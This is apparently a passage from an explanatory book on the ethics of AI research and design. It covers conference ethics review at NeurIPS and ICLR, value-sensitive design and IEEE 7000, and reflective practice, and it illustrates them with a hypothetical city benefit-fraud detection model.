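The panel has no authority over suppliers that don't apply for university grants. If the second city buys its model from one of them, no panel will review the proposal. The panel is also unlikely to ask whether the first city would do better to spend the money on clearer forms, because it sees only projects that the funder already wants to support.

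One of the first-year researchers, who worked in medicine, complained that the panel had not helped his team decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. The fraud team would face the same difficulty, since it could leave the review with a better model and still not know whether it is good enough for 25% of the flags to be correct.

### Impact statements

Conferences review a project only after the researchers have finished most of the work. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues nevertheless proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the negative effects of their research. They hoped this would inform other researchers about possible harms and encourage work on preventing them.

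NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of positive and negative effects. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that the instructions were confusing. The conference told authors that it could not reject a paper solely for its statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and most of the others had one of about 100 words.

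Nanayakkara and colleagues put the 1,899 accepted papers in random order and read 300 statements before new ones stopped adding anything. Some authors discussed specific effects, such as how their method might affect parole decisions or the environmental harm from training their models. Others listed only benefits, or named a broad field that their work might help without explaining how. Some wrote that the effects were hard to discuss because they would depend on the application.

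Carolyn Ashurst, who had co-written an unofficial guide to the statements, published another analysis with different colleagues in 2022. They also found that some authors engaged with possible harms more than others.

The earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues studied almost never mentioned possible harm, so even a vague statement is a change. But the statements show only what authors were willing to write. In a survey of 50 researchers that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, respondents tended to see the statement as a burden, and most of those who wrote one spent less than two hours on it. The Stanford engineer's team also spent two hours, but it could still change its design, whereas the NeurIPS authors had finished theirs.

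### From statements to ethics flags

NeurIPS also lets peer reviewers flag papers for ethics review. The programme chairs reported that they sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in 2020 and rejected four of them on ethical grounds. In 2021 the conference rejected one paper for ethical reasons and accepted several others on condition that the authors made changes.

The number of flags then grew, but more slowly than submissions. NeurIPS reported that reviewers flagged 474 of 10,858 submissions (4.4%) in 2022 and 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) in 2023. The share fell most among papers that introduce datasets and tests, from 25% to 11%. The chairs of the ethics review took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could equally mean that reviewers had become less strict, or that they would flag only a limited number, since they flagged 112 of these papers in 2022 and 107 in 2023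 while the number submitted more than doubled.

The chairs also reported that concerns about discrimination, bias and fairness had nearly tripled as a share of the main conference's flagged papers, from 13.0% to 33.7%. They seem to have divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. With the right total, the 2023 share is 30.9%, about 2.4 times the 2022 share. Some of that increase probably comes from a change to the form, which required reviewers to name an area of concern in 2023 but not in 2022.

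Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS recommend ways to reduce harm, but the programme committee decides whether to accept a paper. In its 2026 call for volunteers, NeurIPS says the main reviews are still the only process for accepting or rejecting papers. In rare cases, the committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and it describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive.

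Because the committee makes the decision, one reviewer with unusual views can't block a paper, but authors can ignore ethical advice unless the committee backs it. The Zurich committee was in much the same position.

### What authors change after a flag

If a conference rejects a paper flagged for an ethical concern, its authors can submit it elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigated what happens to the concern after resubmission. The study used ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, because it publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers.

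Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later versions of these by title, authors and wording, read each likely match, and confirmed 446. They then located the part of the research that had worried the reviewer and compared it in the two versions.

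| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the team could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

The researchers changed what they did in 76 cases (17%), for example by removing details that could identify people or restricting access to their data. In the other 83%, they changed the wording at most.

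The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. This makes strategic sense because the next conference will usually have different reviewers, who may not notice the problem. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the others wanted better experiments or clearer arguments.

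Three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to be interviewed. One said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted that some of the concerns were fair but saw review as "an editorial process" and rewrote the paper for computer scientists. The third, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, compared review to a coin flip. Three people are too few to represent a field, and those who agreed may have felt more strongly about peer review than those who didn't.

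The 17% figure could overstate the flags' influence, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. It could also be far too low, because Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that researchers dropped because of a flag, which left no second version. They found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. If researchers dropped one in ten of those projects because of the flag, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 that changed. Nobody knows the true number, and authors have many other reasons to give up on a rejected paper.

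The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were not rejected or withdrawn. A conference has more power over those papers because it can insist on changes before publishing them, as NeurIPS did in 2021.

Not every flag required a change. Reviewers can misread a paper, and in six of the 25 cases that the team read closely, the relevant safeguard had been part of the research before the flag. The team chose the 25 for variety, so they don't indicate how common this is among the 446. It would also help to know how often authors ignore technical criticism after a rejection. If they ignore most of it too, the finding reflects how authors handle resubmission in general more than how they respond to ethical concerns.

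Even so, half of the authors who resubmitted made no visible change in response to the concern, although a single sentence would have counted as a change of wording. Suppose a reviewer flags a paper on the fraud model because it gives higher scores to claimants with missing documents. The authors could remove that information and rerun all their tests, which might take weeks and make the results look worse. They could instead add a sentence about the problem to the paper's limitations, or send the paper unchanged to another conference and hope for a different reviewer.

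### Disclosing past flags

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal would make the last of these options harder. Authors who resubmit a paper would have to tell the new conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then look at the concern. The ordinary reviewers would not learn about the flag, so it should not affect how they judge the paper on other grounds.

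A mistaken flag would also follow a paper to its next conference, and there could be many mistaken flags, since most flags seem to come from a single reviewer. The proposal handles this fairly well by letting authors dispute the concern and by not binding the new conference to the earlier verdict. Reviewers might hesitate to flag a paper if they knew the flag would last, though they might also take more care.

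Enforcement is harder. A conference could check disclosures against ICLR's public reviews, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Authors could also avoid the rule by submitting to a conference that hasn't adopted it or by posting the paper online themselves. Conferences would also need reviewers for the extra reading. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, so reading the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR in 2026 just once would require at least 220 people.

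Even with disclosure, the review would still come at the end of the project. If an author learns then of a serious flaw in how she collected her data, she can't fix it without starting over.

### Reviewing projects earlier

Nishi and colleagues therefore also propose that conferences require a short, early ethics submission before researchers can submit the full paper. This responds to the Collingridge dilemma by moving the discussion to a time when the research is still easy to change. It would have helped the Stanford researcher who had already collected his data.

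Early reviewers know less about what a project will become. The Zurich committee reviewed the plan months in advance and authorised a different experiment from the one that took place. Early review would work better if researchers had to report major changes, as they do to an IRB, and if someone compared the finished paper with the original promises. At Stanford, researchers report on their commitments in their annual grant reports.

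Funders are probably in a better position than conferences to review projects at the start. Many researchers don't yet know which conference they will submit to, and plenty of projects never become papers, so conferences would review a lot of work they would never see again. A funder already reads the proposal and controls the money. But funders can't reach projects that need no grant, which includes most research inside companies, whereas a conference can question anyone who wants to publish there.

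Both would have to find enough reviewers. Magnus says that expanding the process is Stanford's biggest challenge, since reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Reviewing in depth only the projects that look risky would reduce the work, but someone would have to identify them. Researchers' own statements are an unreliable guide, since Stanford's panel often found issues that the applicants had missed.

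A funder that can't review every project could test whether early review works by choosing at random which projects get a full panel. It could then compare each project's first proposal with the finished research in both groups, as Nishi and colleagues did with two versions of a paper. Readers who didn't know which projects had been through the panel could judge whether the changes had made the research safer.

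## How does value-sensitive design turn values into requirements?

When a review panel tells a fraud team to treat claimants fairly, somebody has to decide what fairness means for the team's system before an engineer can program it. Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for making such decisions while a system is still easy to change. Designers identify the people a system will affect, find out what matters to them, and turn the answers into requirements, which are specific things the finished system must or must not do.

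Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues developed the method from the 1990s onwards. They define a value as anything a person or group considers important in life, but concentrate on moral values such as privacy and freedom from bias. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning distinguish these from ease of use with an example from Nielsen that closely resembles the benefit-fraud case. Nielsen imagined a computer system that asks people claiming unemployment benefits many personal questions and checks their answers for inconsistencies. People might reject the system because it invades their privacy, even if it scores highly for usability.

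### Three kinds of investigation

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they either study which values the technology's features help or hinder, or design new features. A project can start with any of these, and designers often return to one because of what they learn in another.

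For example, Friedman's team began an early project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, with the concept of informed consent. They concluded that a website has a user's consent only if it discloses the likely benefits and harms and the user understands them, is not coerced, is competent to decide, and has a clear opportunity to refuse.

The team then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer versions against these criteria. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default without notifying new users. The researchers therefore redesigned the Mozilla browser. They added a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Users could click an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it.

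Trials of the new design led the team to add minimal distraction as a criterion. People who are constantly asked for consent stop reading the requests and accept or refuse automatically. A caseworker who sees the same warning about errors on all 6,500 fraud flags would probably stop reading it too.

### Finding the stakeholders

Designers tend to think first of direct stakeholders, who use the system, and can forget the indirect stakeholders it affects. Friedman and her colleagues considered both groups when they studied whether a large screen showing a live outdoor scene could do office workers as much good as a window. They realised early on that the camera would also film people crossing the plaza outside, who wouldn't know they were being shown in an office. They surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, which a study of the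 office workers alone would not have revealed.

In *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), Friedman and Hendry advise designers to list roles instead of individuals, because one person can have several. A caseworker who reads fraud flags may also claim benefits. They also suggest looking for roles that nobody intended, such as the trusted employee who becomes a thief. In the benefit-fraud case, a caseworker might look up a former partner's address, or a claimant might work out which documents keep a score low.

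Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder of some systems, so Friedman and colleagues give priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. People who have fled violent homes belong on the fraud team's list because the system affects them strongly, and taxpayers belong there because they are a large group it affects somewhat.

Friedman and colleagues recommend that designers ask stakeholders "Why?" more than once in interviews. A claimant might tell the fraud team that she doesn't want letters sent to her old address. If the interviewer asks why, she may explain that the man she fled still lives there. The team then has a safety requirement that it would not have found by studying error rates.

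### From values to norms to requirements

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a tool called the values hierarchy for getting from a general value to something an engineer can build. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes its three levels. Values are at the top. Below them are norms, which express what respecting a value involves in a particular setting, and at the bottom are design requirements. The fraud team's hierarchy might include these entries:

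| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Honest claimants should run a similar risk of a wrong flag, whichever group they belong to | The model wrongly flags no group at more than 1.25 times another group's rate, and the team tests this before each release |
| Welfare | Nobody should lose income because of an unchecked flag | The software can't suspend a payment until a caseworker has read the file and entered a reason |
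| Accountability | Claimants should be able to challenge a decision | Every letter gives the reason for the decision, names the office responsible and explains how to appeal |
| Safety | Contact from the city should not expose anyone to violence | The system sends letters only to the claimant's current address |

Designers can also work upwards, by asking what an existing requirement is for. If the second city's staff asked this about the rule that stops payment on a flag alone, they would soon identify saving public money as its purpose, but they would have more trouble connecting the rule to anything they owe claimants.

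Each step down the hierarchy involves a choice. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* describes moving between the levels as translation, not deduction. Nobody can derive the number 1.25 from the idea of fairness, so a team that chooses it should be able to explain to claimants in the worse-off group why a risk 25% higher than other people's is acceptable.

People can also disagree about what the value itself means. Van de Poel gives three accounts of privacy that would lead to different designs. If privacy is secrecy, the city should give the model as little personal information as possible. If it is control, claimants should decide who uses their information, although someone who needs rent money is hardly free to refuse. On the third account, information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which people gave it, so the model might not be able to use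 records people sent in to get help with rent.

### Testing the fairness requirement

Suppose 8,000 of the 98,000 honest claims are missing a document and the model wrongly flags 1,200 of them, or 15%. The other 3,700 wrong flags fall on the 90,000 honest claims with complete files, a rate of about 4.1%. The first rate is about 3.6 times the second, so the model fails the test and the team can't release it.

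To meet the requirement without changing anything for other claimants, the team would have to cut the rate of wrong flags on incomplete files to about 5.1%, or roughly 410 wrong flags instead of 1,200. It might do this by removing information about missing documents from the data and retraining the model. But the model would also pass if the rate for incomplete files stayed at 15% and the rate for complete files rose to 12%, because 15% is 1.25 times 12%. The number of honest households flagged would then rise from 4,900 to 12,000. The team therefore needs a second requirement, for example that the model wrongly flags no more than 5% of honest claims overall.

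The test also depends on knowing which claims are honest, so the city has to investigate some at random. A random sample of 2,000 claims would include only about 160 honest ones with missing documents. If the true rate of wrong flags in this group were 5%, the model would flag about eight of them, but the number could easily be four or twelve by chance, so the team couldn't tell whether the model had passed. It could fix this by sampling more of the incomplete files, but that would mean investigating more of the people the requirement is supposed to protect.

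### Settling a value tension

A value tension is a conflict between two values that a design cannot fully serve together. Friedman and Hendry prefer this term to "trade-off", which they think leads designers to assume they must sacrifice one value to support another.

Fairness and privacy conflict in the benefit-fraud case. To learn whether the model treats people who have fled violence worse than others, the city has to know who they are. But a list of their names in a benefits database would be dangerous if the wrong person saw it.

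Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such a conflict. Designers can put both values on one scale and choose the design with the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis, though few people would agree on a price for a leaked address. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets both. They can also specify one of the values differently. For example, the fraud team could compare complete with incomplete files, which the city can already tell apart, but this is a rough substitute because some people who fled have all their documents.

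The fourth way is to invent a design that avoids the conflict. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts an example that van de Poel uses in his lectures. Dutch engineers planned to dam the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, to protect the land behind it from flooding. Fishermen and environmental groups objected because the dam would destroy the saltwater ecosystem. The engineers instead designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

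The fraud team could try something similar with a charity that runs shelters. With its clients' consent, the charity could check how many of their honest claims the model had flagged and give the city only the totals, so the city would learn the error rate but no names. The clients who agreed might differ from those who refused, and the charity would need to be paid for its time. A reasonable compromise would be to compare complete and incomplete files before every release and ask the charity to run its check once a year.

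When stakeholders disagree with each other, designers can use a method called value dams and flows. They drop any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose (a dam), then favour the remaining options that many stakeholders like (a flow). Friedman and Hendry report that researchers have typically set the threshold for a dam at around 7% to 10%, but they call the right figure an open question.

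Miller, Friedman and Jancke used the method to design a system for engineers at a large software company to share code and answer each other's questions. Such systems often fail because a few people do most of the work and everyone else benefits. Contributors also worried about their privacy and reputation. The researchers surveyed staff about possible features, such as anonymous posts, and about management policies, such as counting contributions in performance reviews. They chose features and policies that suited the contributors. A unit of the company adopted the system, and managers decided to release it across an organisation of more than 30,000 software engineers.

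A percentage threshold could work badly in the benefit-fraud case. If 2% of claimants have fled violent homes and all of them strongly oppose a feature, their opposition still falls well short of the 7% threshold. The team could avoid this by applying the threshold within each stakeholder group, provided it had identified these claimants as a group.

### The IEEE 7000 process

VSD lets designers choose their methods and the order in which they use them. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, regard this as a weakness because companies have no strict process to follow. Friedman and Hendry reply that they are reluctant to prescribe methods because the right method depends on the project and its stage.

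IEEE, the engineers' institute whose code appeared earlier, approved a standard process in June 2021. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote it. As she and Winkler describe it, an organisation goes through these steps:

1. Its leaders commit time and money, and a specialist called a Value Lead guides the work. This person is not "the person in charge of ethics", because managers and engineers share that responsibility.
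2. The team describes how the system will operate and brings in representatives of the stakeholders.
3. The team and the representatives answer three questions. What good and harm would the system do if people used it widely? How would it affect the character of those people over time? Which principles that the system affects do team members consider important enough to preserve in society?
4. The team groups the answers under core values, then consults law and philosophy for anything the stakeholders missed.
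5. Leaders and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. They consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society and whether the organisation is using people merely as a means.
6. The team turns the values into "ethical value requirements", with measurable thresholds where possible, and records them in a Value Register.
7. For each requirement, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting it and designs a control against each threat. If the stakes are high, it also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and records the risk that remains.
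8. After release, the team checks whether the system supports the values as planned and repeats the analysis if it doesn't.

The three questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and roughly concern consequences, character and duty. Engineers on the fraud model would probably think of consequences unprompted. The question about character could lead them to consider how a caseworker who reads only suspicious files may come to regard every claimant as a suspect. The team could then mix unflagged files into her pile without telling her which are which. This would also give the city some of the random checks it needs.

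One threat to the fairness requirement is that next year's training data comes mostly from a district where investigators have been especially active. A suitable control is software that blocks a release until the model passes the test. Other requirements depend on the organisation. If a caseworker needs half an hour to read each flagged file, 6,500 files will take 3,250 hours, or about two full-time caseworkers for a year. If the city won't pay for them, it can't keep its promise that someone will read every file properly.

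The Value Register lets an auditor trace a requirement back to the value behind it and see how the city ranked that value. But the city might not publish the register, and it doesn't have to follow the process at all. The standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), describes its use as "wholly voluntary".

### What machine learning adds

An engineer can write code that keeps a payment going until a caseworker enters a reason for stopping it. Getting a trained model to flag two groups at similar rates takes repeated training and measurement, and the next round of training may undo the result. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a related argument by Umbrello and van de Poel that designers need to pay attention to the values these systems learn, because people don't clearly understand how the systems acquire knowledge.

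The fraud model can also distort the data engineers use to train its successor. If caseworkers investigate only flagged claims, they will never discover the 400 frauds the model missed, and the city's records will list those claims as honest. A model trained on these records will be even less likely to flag similar claims. The team therefore needs to keep investigating some claims at random after release and to agree in advance what result would make it withdraw the model.

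Stakeholders can take part in training a system as well as planning it. Zhu and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018, calling it value-sensitive algorithm design and using Wikipedia as their case. As Kwon and colleagues summarise it, community members guide critical decisions throughout the development of a machine-learning system. On the fraud project, claimants and caseworkers could help decide whether a late wage report counts as fraud, then check an early version's flags for mistakes that engineers wouldn't recognise.

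People's values can change after release too. Van de Poel mentions Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera. People felt it intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording, so protecting the recorded information was not enough.

Customers and users may also change how a system behaves. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and carries out tasks. A language model labelled each post with the value at stake and whether the user described it as met. Users described the value as met in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did a task, but in only 34.7% of those about the money or effort it took and 10.7% of those about exposure to risk. The last figure is low partly by definition, since someone who reports a risk is usually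 describing a value the agent failed to support.

Ma and colleagues also found that values came up disproportionately often in connection with conditions that users set themselves, such as how much the agent could spend, which files it could access and when it had to ask permission. Reddit users do not represent all agent users, but the finding is a reason for designers to write requirements for a system's settings as well as its model. The fraud model's most important setting is the score at which it flags a claim. If the city lowers that score after release, the supplier's fairness test no longer applies, so the team should require a new test whenever anyone changes the score.

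### Evidence that the method works

Van de Poel finds few good examples in which designers followed such a method from start to finish, dealt with several values, and had the results systematically evaluated. He adds that there is no good way yet to check whether a finished design embodies the values its makers intended. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen address this problem for public-sector AI, which includes the fraud model, in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*.

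Much of the evidence comes from people who helped create the methods. The software company's decision to expand its code-sharing system shows that its managers found the system useful. But no one compared it with a system designed in the ordinary way, and the incentives in performance reviews might have been enough to make it succeed.

Spiekermann and Winkler report that students who applied their approach to a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 ways the platform could violate people's values and 63 ways it could promote them. They also report that, across three case studies, the approach detected ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development does. This is good evidence that the questions make people think of more harms. It doesn't show how many of the harms were serious or how many the companies prevented.

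They also quote the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, who said that the approach would change 80–85% of how one designs a system and that he would "definitely use it again". He was speaking to Spiekermann, who had led the work. An earlier account, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), described the approach's chances of success as "unknown".

### Moral values and mere preferences

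If designers count whatever people consider important as a value, they may build prejudice into a system. Residents might, for example, tell the fraud team that the city should check recent immigrants more strictly than everyone else. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) describes this objection from the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, who argued that VSD can't separate genuine moral values from the "preferences, wishes and whims" of the people involved. She proposed that designers adopt an explicit ethical theory, as did Jacobs and Huldtgren separately.

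Conwill and colleagues used Catholic Social Teaching to identify seven design patterns for social media. They also interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who generally agreed that the patterns expressed the intended virtues. But a city whose residents hold many faiths or none would struggle to justify a fraud-detection system by appealing to Catholic teaching.

Friedman and Hendry leave the choice of moral theory to each project, as long as the designers explain the moral basis of their work. Van de Poel agrees that designers shouldn't take stakeholders' statements at face value, and suggests that both groups deliberate together about which values they have good reason to pursue. He thinks tying the method to one moral theory would be a mistake when people disagree about which is right. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) also supports using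 several theories, because each draws attention to different features of a technology.

These replies give good reasons not to rely on a single theory, but they offer no guidance for when theories conflict. A team can often reject a preference without resolving such a conflict. For example, checking immigrants more strictly because residents dislike them would fail a test based on equal respect, and it would waste investigators' time if immigrants were no more likely to commit fraud. Cases are harder when both sides have a moral reason, as when a taxpayer wants stolen money back and a claimant fears losing her rent money.

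### Ready-made lists of values

Friedman and colleagues published a list of 13 values that often matter in system design, including privacy, trust and calmness. Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that values depend on local circumstances and that designers who start from concepts can miss what people care about in their daily lives.

Spiekermann and Winkler describe a comparison that seems to support this objection. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking customers inside a fashion shop that wanted to attract older people. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and decided that privacy was the most important issue. The other group had not read the list. They talked to older customers in the shop and found that these customers mainly wanted help from staff, and cared less about privacy if sharing their location got them that help. Because the groups differed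 in two ways, the comparison can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of meeting the customers.

Friedman and Hendry accept that any list of values is incomplete and may favour some people's values over others'. They still think a list is useful, because without one every team would have to start from scratch and could more easily ignore values altogether. They also point out, in reply to critics, that VSD has never required designers to begin with concepts.

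A sensible compromise is to talk to stakeholders first and use the list afterwards to check for gaps, much as the IEEE process uses law and philosophy. The fraud team would hear from claimants about the dangerous letters, and might see from the list that it should also ask about informed consent, which claimants who urgently need money may not think to mention.

### Designers who speak for others

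Designers decide whom to interview, what the answers mean and which answers become requirements, so they may present their own opinions as the stakeholders'. Borning and Muller proposed in 2012 that researchers describe their own backgrounds and perspectives, and Friedman and Hendry now recommend this. Such descriptions help readers judge the work, but they don't give the people affected more say in the design.

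Borning had faced the problem on UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city would grow under different transport and land-use policies. Its designers tended to favour protecting the environment, while some stakeholders cared more about economic development. The team scheduled regular reviews to check that it was treating these views even-handedly. It also let people choose which results to see, such as the amount of rural land lost to building, so that they could judge each policy by their own values.

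The fraud team can't leave the choice to each user in this way, because a claim either gets a flag or doesn't. Somebody has to decide between competing values, and Friedman and Hendry write that this is "ultimately the responsibility of the designer". Van de Poel warns that negotiation doesn't solve the problem, since a compromise may reflect the wishes of the most powerful. Claimants may also be afraid to criticise an office that pays their rent. The team could interview them through an independent claimants' organisation and give that organisation a vote on the requirements, but only if the city agreed to share its power.

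### Designing something that should not exist

Friedman and colleagues quote Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint that where a simple man might ask whether we need these things, technology asks "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?" VSD is open to the same criticism, because a team may write careful requirements for a fraud model without ever asking whether the city needs one. Van de Poel accepts a version of this criticism, warning that designers who concentrate on technology may work on the problems they can solve instead of the real ones.

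Friedman and Hendry reply that a design team may decide to build nothing, or recommend returning to an older technology, such as paper ballots in place of unreliable voting machines. They suggest that a team pause if it can't find an acceptable way to settle a value tension, and wait for better ideas or different circumstances.

Kwon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after showing 21 Korean Christians four ideas for AI systems that would assist with prayer. Participants often felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, and the researchers argue that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice. This was easier to recommend because the systems were only ideas and no customer was expecting a product.

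A commercial team has less freedom to reconsider its purpose. Spiekermann and Winkler found that the telemedicine company's managers were less willing to do so because they had already decided what the business was for, and recommend starting in the earliest phase of a project. For the city, that would mean comparing the fraud model with clearer forms and extra caseworkers before asking anyone to build the model.

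## What does reflective practice add?

Value-sensitive design usually begins after someone has proposed a system. Reflective practice is the habit of examining one's own assumptions and framing of a problem during the work. It is meant to make a team ask, for example, why a city thinks fraud is its main problem.

### Framing the problem

Donald Schön, who taught at MIT, studied how architects, psychotherapists, engineers and managers think while they work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he argued that professionals do more than apply scientific knowledge to problems that clients hand them. Clients bring confused situations, and the professional has to decide what to pay attention to and what would count as an improvement, which Schön called problem setting. Technical skill can't do this, because it only helps once somebody has chosen the goal.

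A benefits office that is losing money might describe the problem as fraud or as forms that people can't fill in correctly. Its description determines whether it treats a claimant who reports her wages a month late as a suspect or as evidence that the form is bad.

Schön distinguished reflection-in-action, which happens during the work, from reflection-on-action, which happens afterwards. An architect reflects in action when a sketch reveals something she didn't intend and she changes her idea of the building. Schön called this response from the material "backtalk", according to *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026).

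For an engineer on the fraud model, backtalk could come from a list of the facts that raise a claim's score most. If missing documents are near the top, she might stop and ask whether the model is detecting fraud or hardship. She could also ask a year after launch, when the number of flags caseworkers had dismissed would give her better evidence. But the model would be much harder to change by then, which is the Collingridge dilemma.

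### Self-criticism in AI research

Philip Agre trained as an AI researcher at MIT in the 1980s. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he described how hard it had been to think outside his field's vocabulary. His colleagues explained intelligent action as making a plan and carrying it out. They defined "plan" precisely in their programs but used the word loosely when they talked about people, so almost anything a person did seemed to confirm the theory.

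Agre took detailed notes on ordinary activities and concluded that people improvise much of what they do. He and David Chapman built Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to its surroundings from moment to moment, without first making a plan. He wanted researchers to keep building systems while criticising the ideas behind them, and to treat a technical dead end as a possible sign of a mistaken assumption.

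The word "fraud" could mislead the city's team in the same way. In the team's code it means whatever past investigators recorded as fraud, but in meetings it means stealing. Engineers who don't notice the difference may believe they have measured theft when they have measured what investigators recorded.

Phoebe Sengers and colleagues turned Agre's approach into a design method in *Reflective Design* (2005). Designers identify a metaphor their field depends on, notice what it leaves out, and build something centred on that. Sengers and colleagues also wanted the finished products to make users reflect. On the fraud project, a caseworker's screen could show a claimant's score next to a list of what the model's data leaves out about her.

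### Responsible innovation

Agre mostly examined his own assumptions. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a four-part method for whole projects and the organisations that fund them.

| Part | What people do | A question for the fraud team |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Ask "what if?" about effects that nobody intends | What if another city stops payments on our flags alone? |
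| Reflexivity | Examine their own assumptions, and accept that others may see the issue differently | Why did we describe the problem as fraud? |
| Inclusion | Bring in people from outside the project | Who can speak for people who never applied? |
| Responsiveness | Change direction because of what they learn | What finding would make us change the project? |

Their main example was a British project on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The researchers wanted to test a balloon and hose using water. An independent panel judged the plan against five criteria, including whether the team had considered future uses and sought the public's views. The panel wanted more work on some of the criteria, so the funders postponed the test. The project's leader later cancelled it, partly because of concerns about a patent application. Reflection had some force because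 the funders could withhold permission, but the patent concerns make it hard to tell how much it affected the cancellation.

### Why computer scientists seldom look ahead

Few researchers anticipate consequences without such pressure. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American institutions, half of them professors and half doctoral students or postdocs. All 20 thought it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some, but none looked for them proactively. They considered them when a grant application, ethics board or conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments on a video of her project.

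The researchers said they lacked a method and didn't know when to start, whom to consult or how much checking was enough. Academic careers also reward fast publication. Students relied on their advisers to notice problems, while some professors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

Some thought the institutional review board would catch such problems, although American boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying research. Others trusted their own intentions, and one said, "Researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful." The fraud team could say the same, since it is trying to protect public money.

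The sample is small, and one student did describe an adviser who turned down an idea because it could be misused. But these researchers already agreed that consequences matter, so telling them again would probably change little. They needed a set time to think about consequences and a way to do it.

### Moral imagination workshops

Google has offered its engineering teams both. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, define moral imagination as the ability to recognise that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that reveal new options or considerations. Teams volunteer for a workshop, which usually lasts one or two days. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, describe how it works:

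1. A facilitator meets the person who requested the workshop, learns about the project, and helps write a story about the technology's future use. The 2023 version set the story five or ten years ahead.
2. Team members discuss their assumptions about the technology, then play the parts of users, regulators, hostile actors and people it affects.
3. The team discusses which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what the team is responsible for, and what it doesn't know.
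4. Participants write "responsibility objectives", such as an investigation or a design change, and add them to the documents they already use to plan their work.
5. Where possible, facilitators check later whether the team acted on them.

The programme ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. Lange and colleagues studied workshop notes and materials, interviewed facilitators and some participants, and observed 10 sessions. They identified 24 ways in which a workshop can fail. In one session, a facilitator misdescribed the team's own system and several engineers visibly withdrew, until a colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held.

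The workshops changed some teams' plans. One product team identified a conflict between fairness and handling more users, and committed to revised objectives for its next development cycle. Teams that put their objectives into planning documents showed signs of returning to them later, while workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little visible lasting effect. Writing the objectives down may have helped, or the most committed teams may have been the ones that did it.

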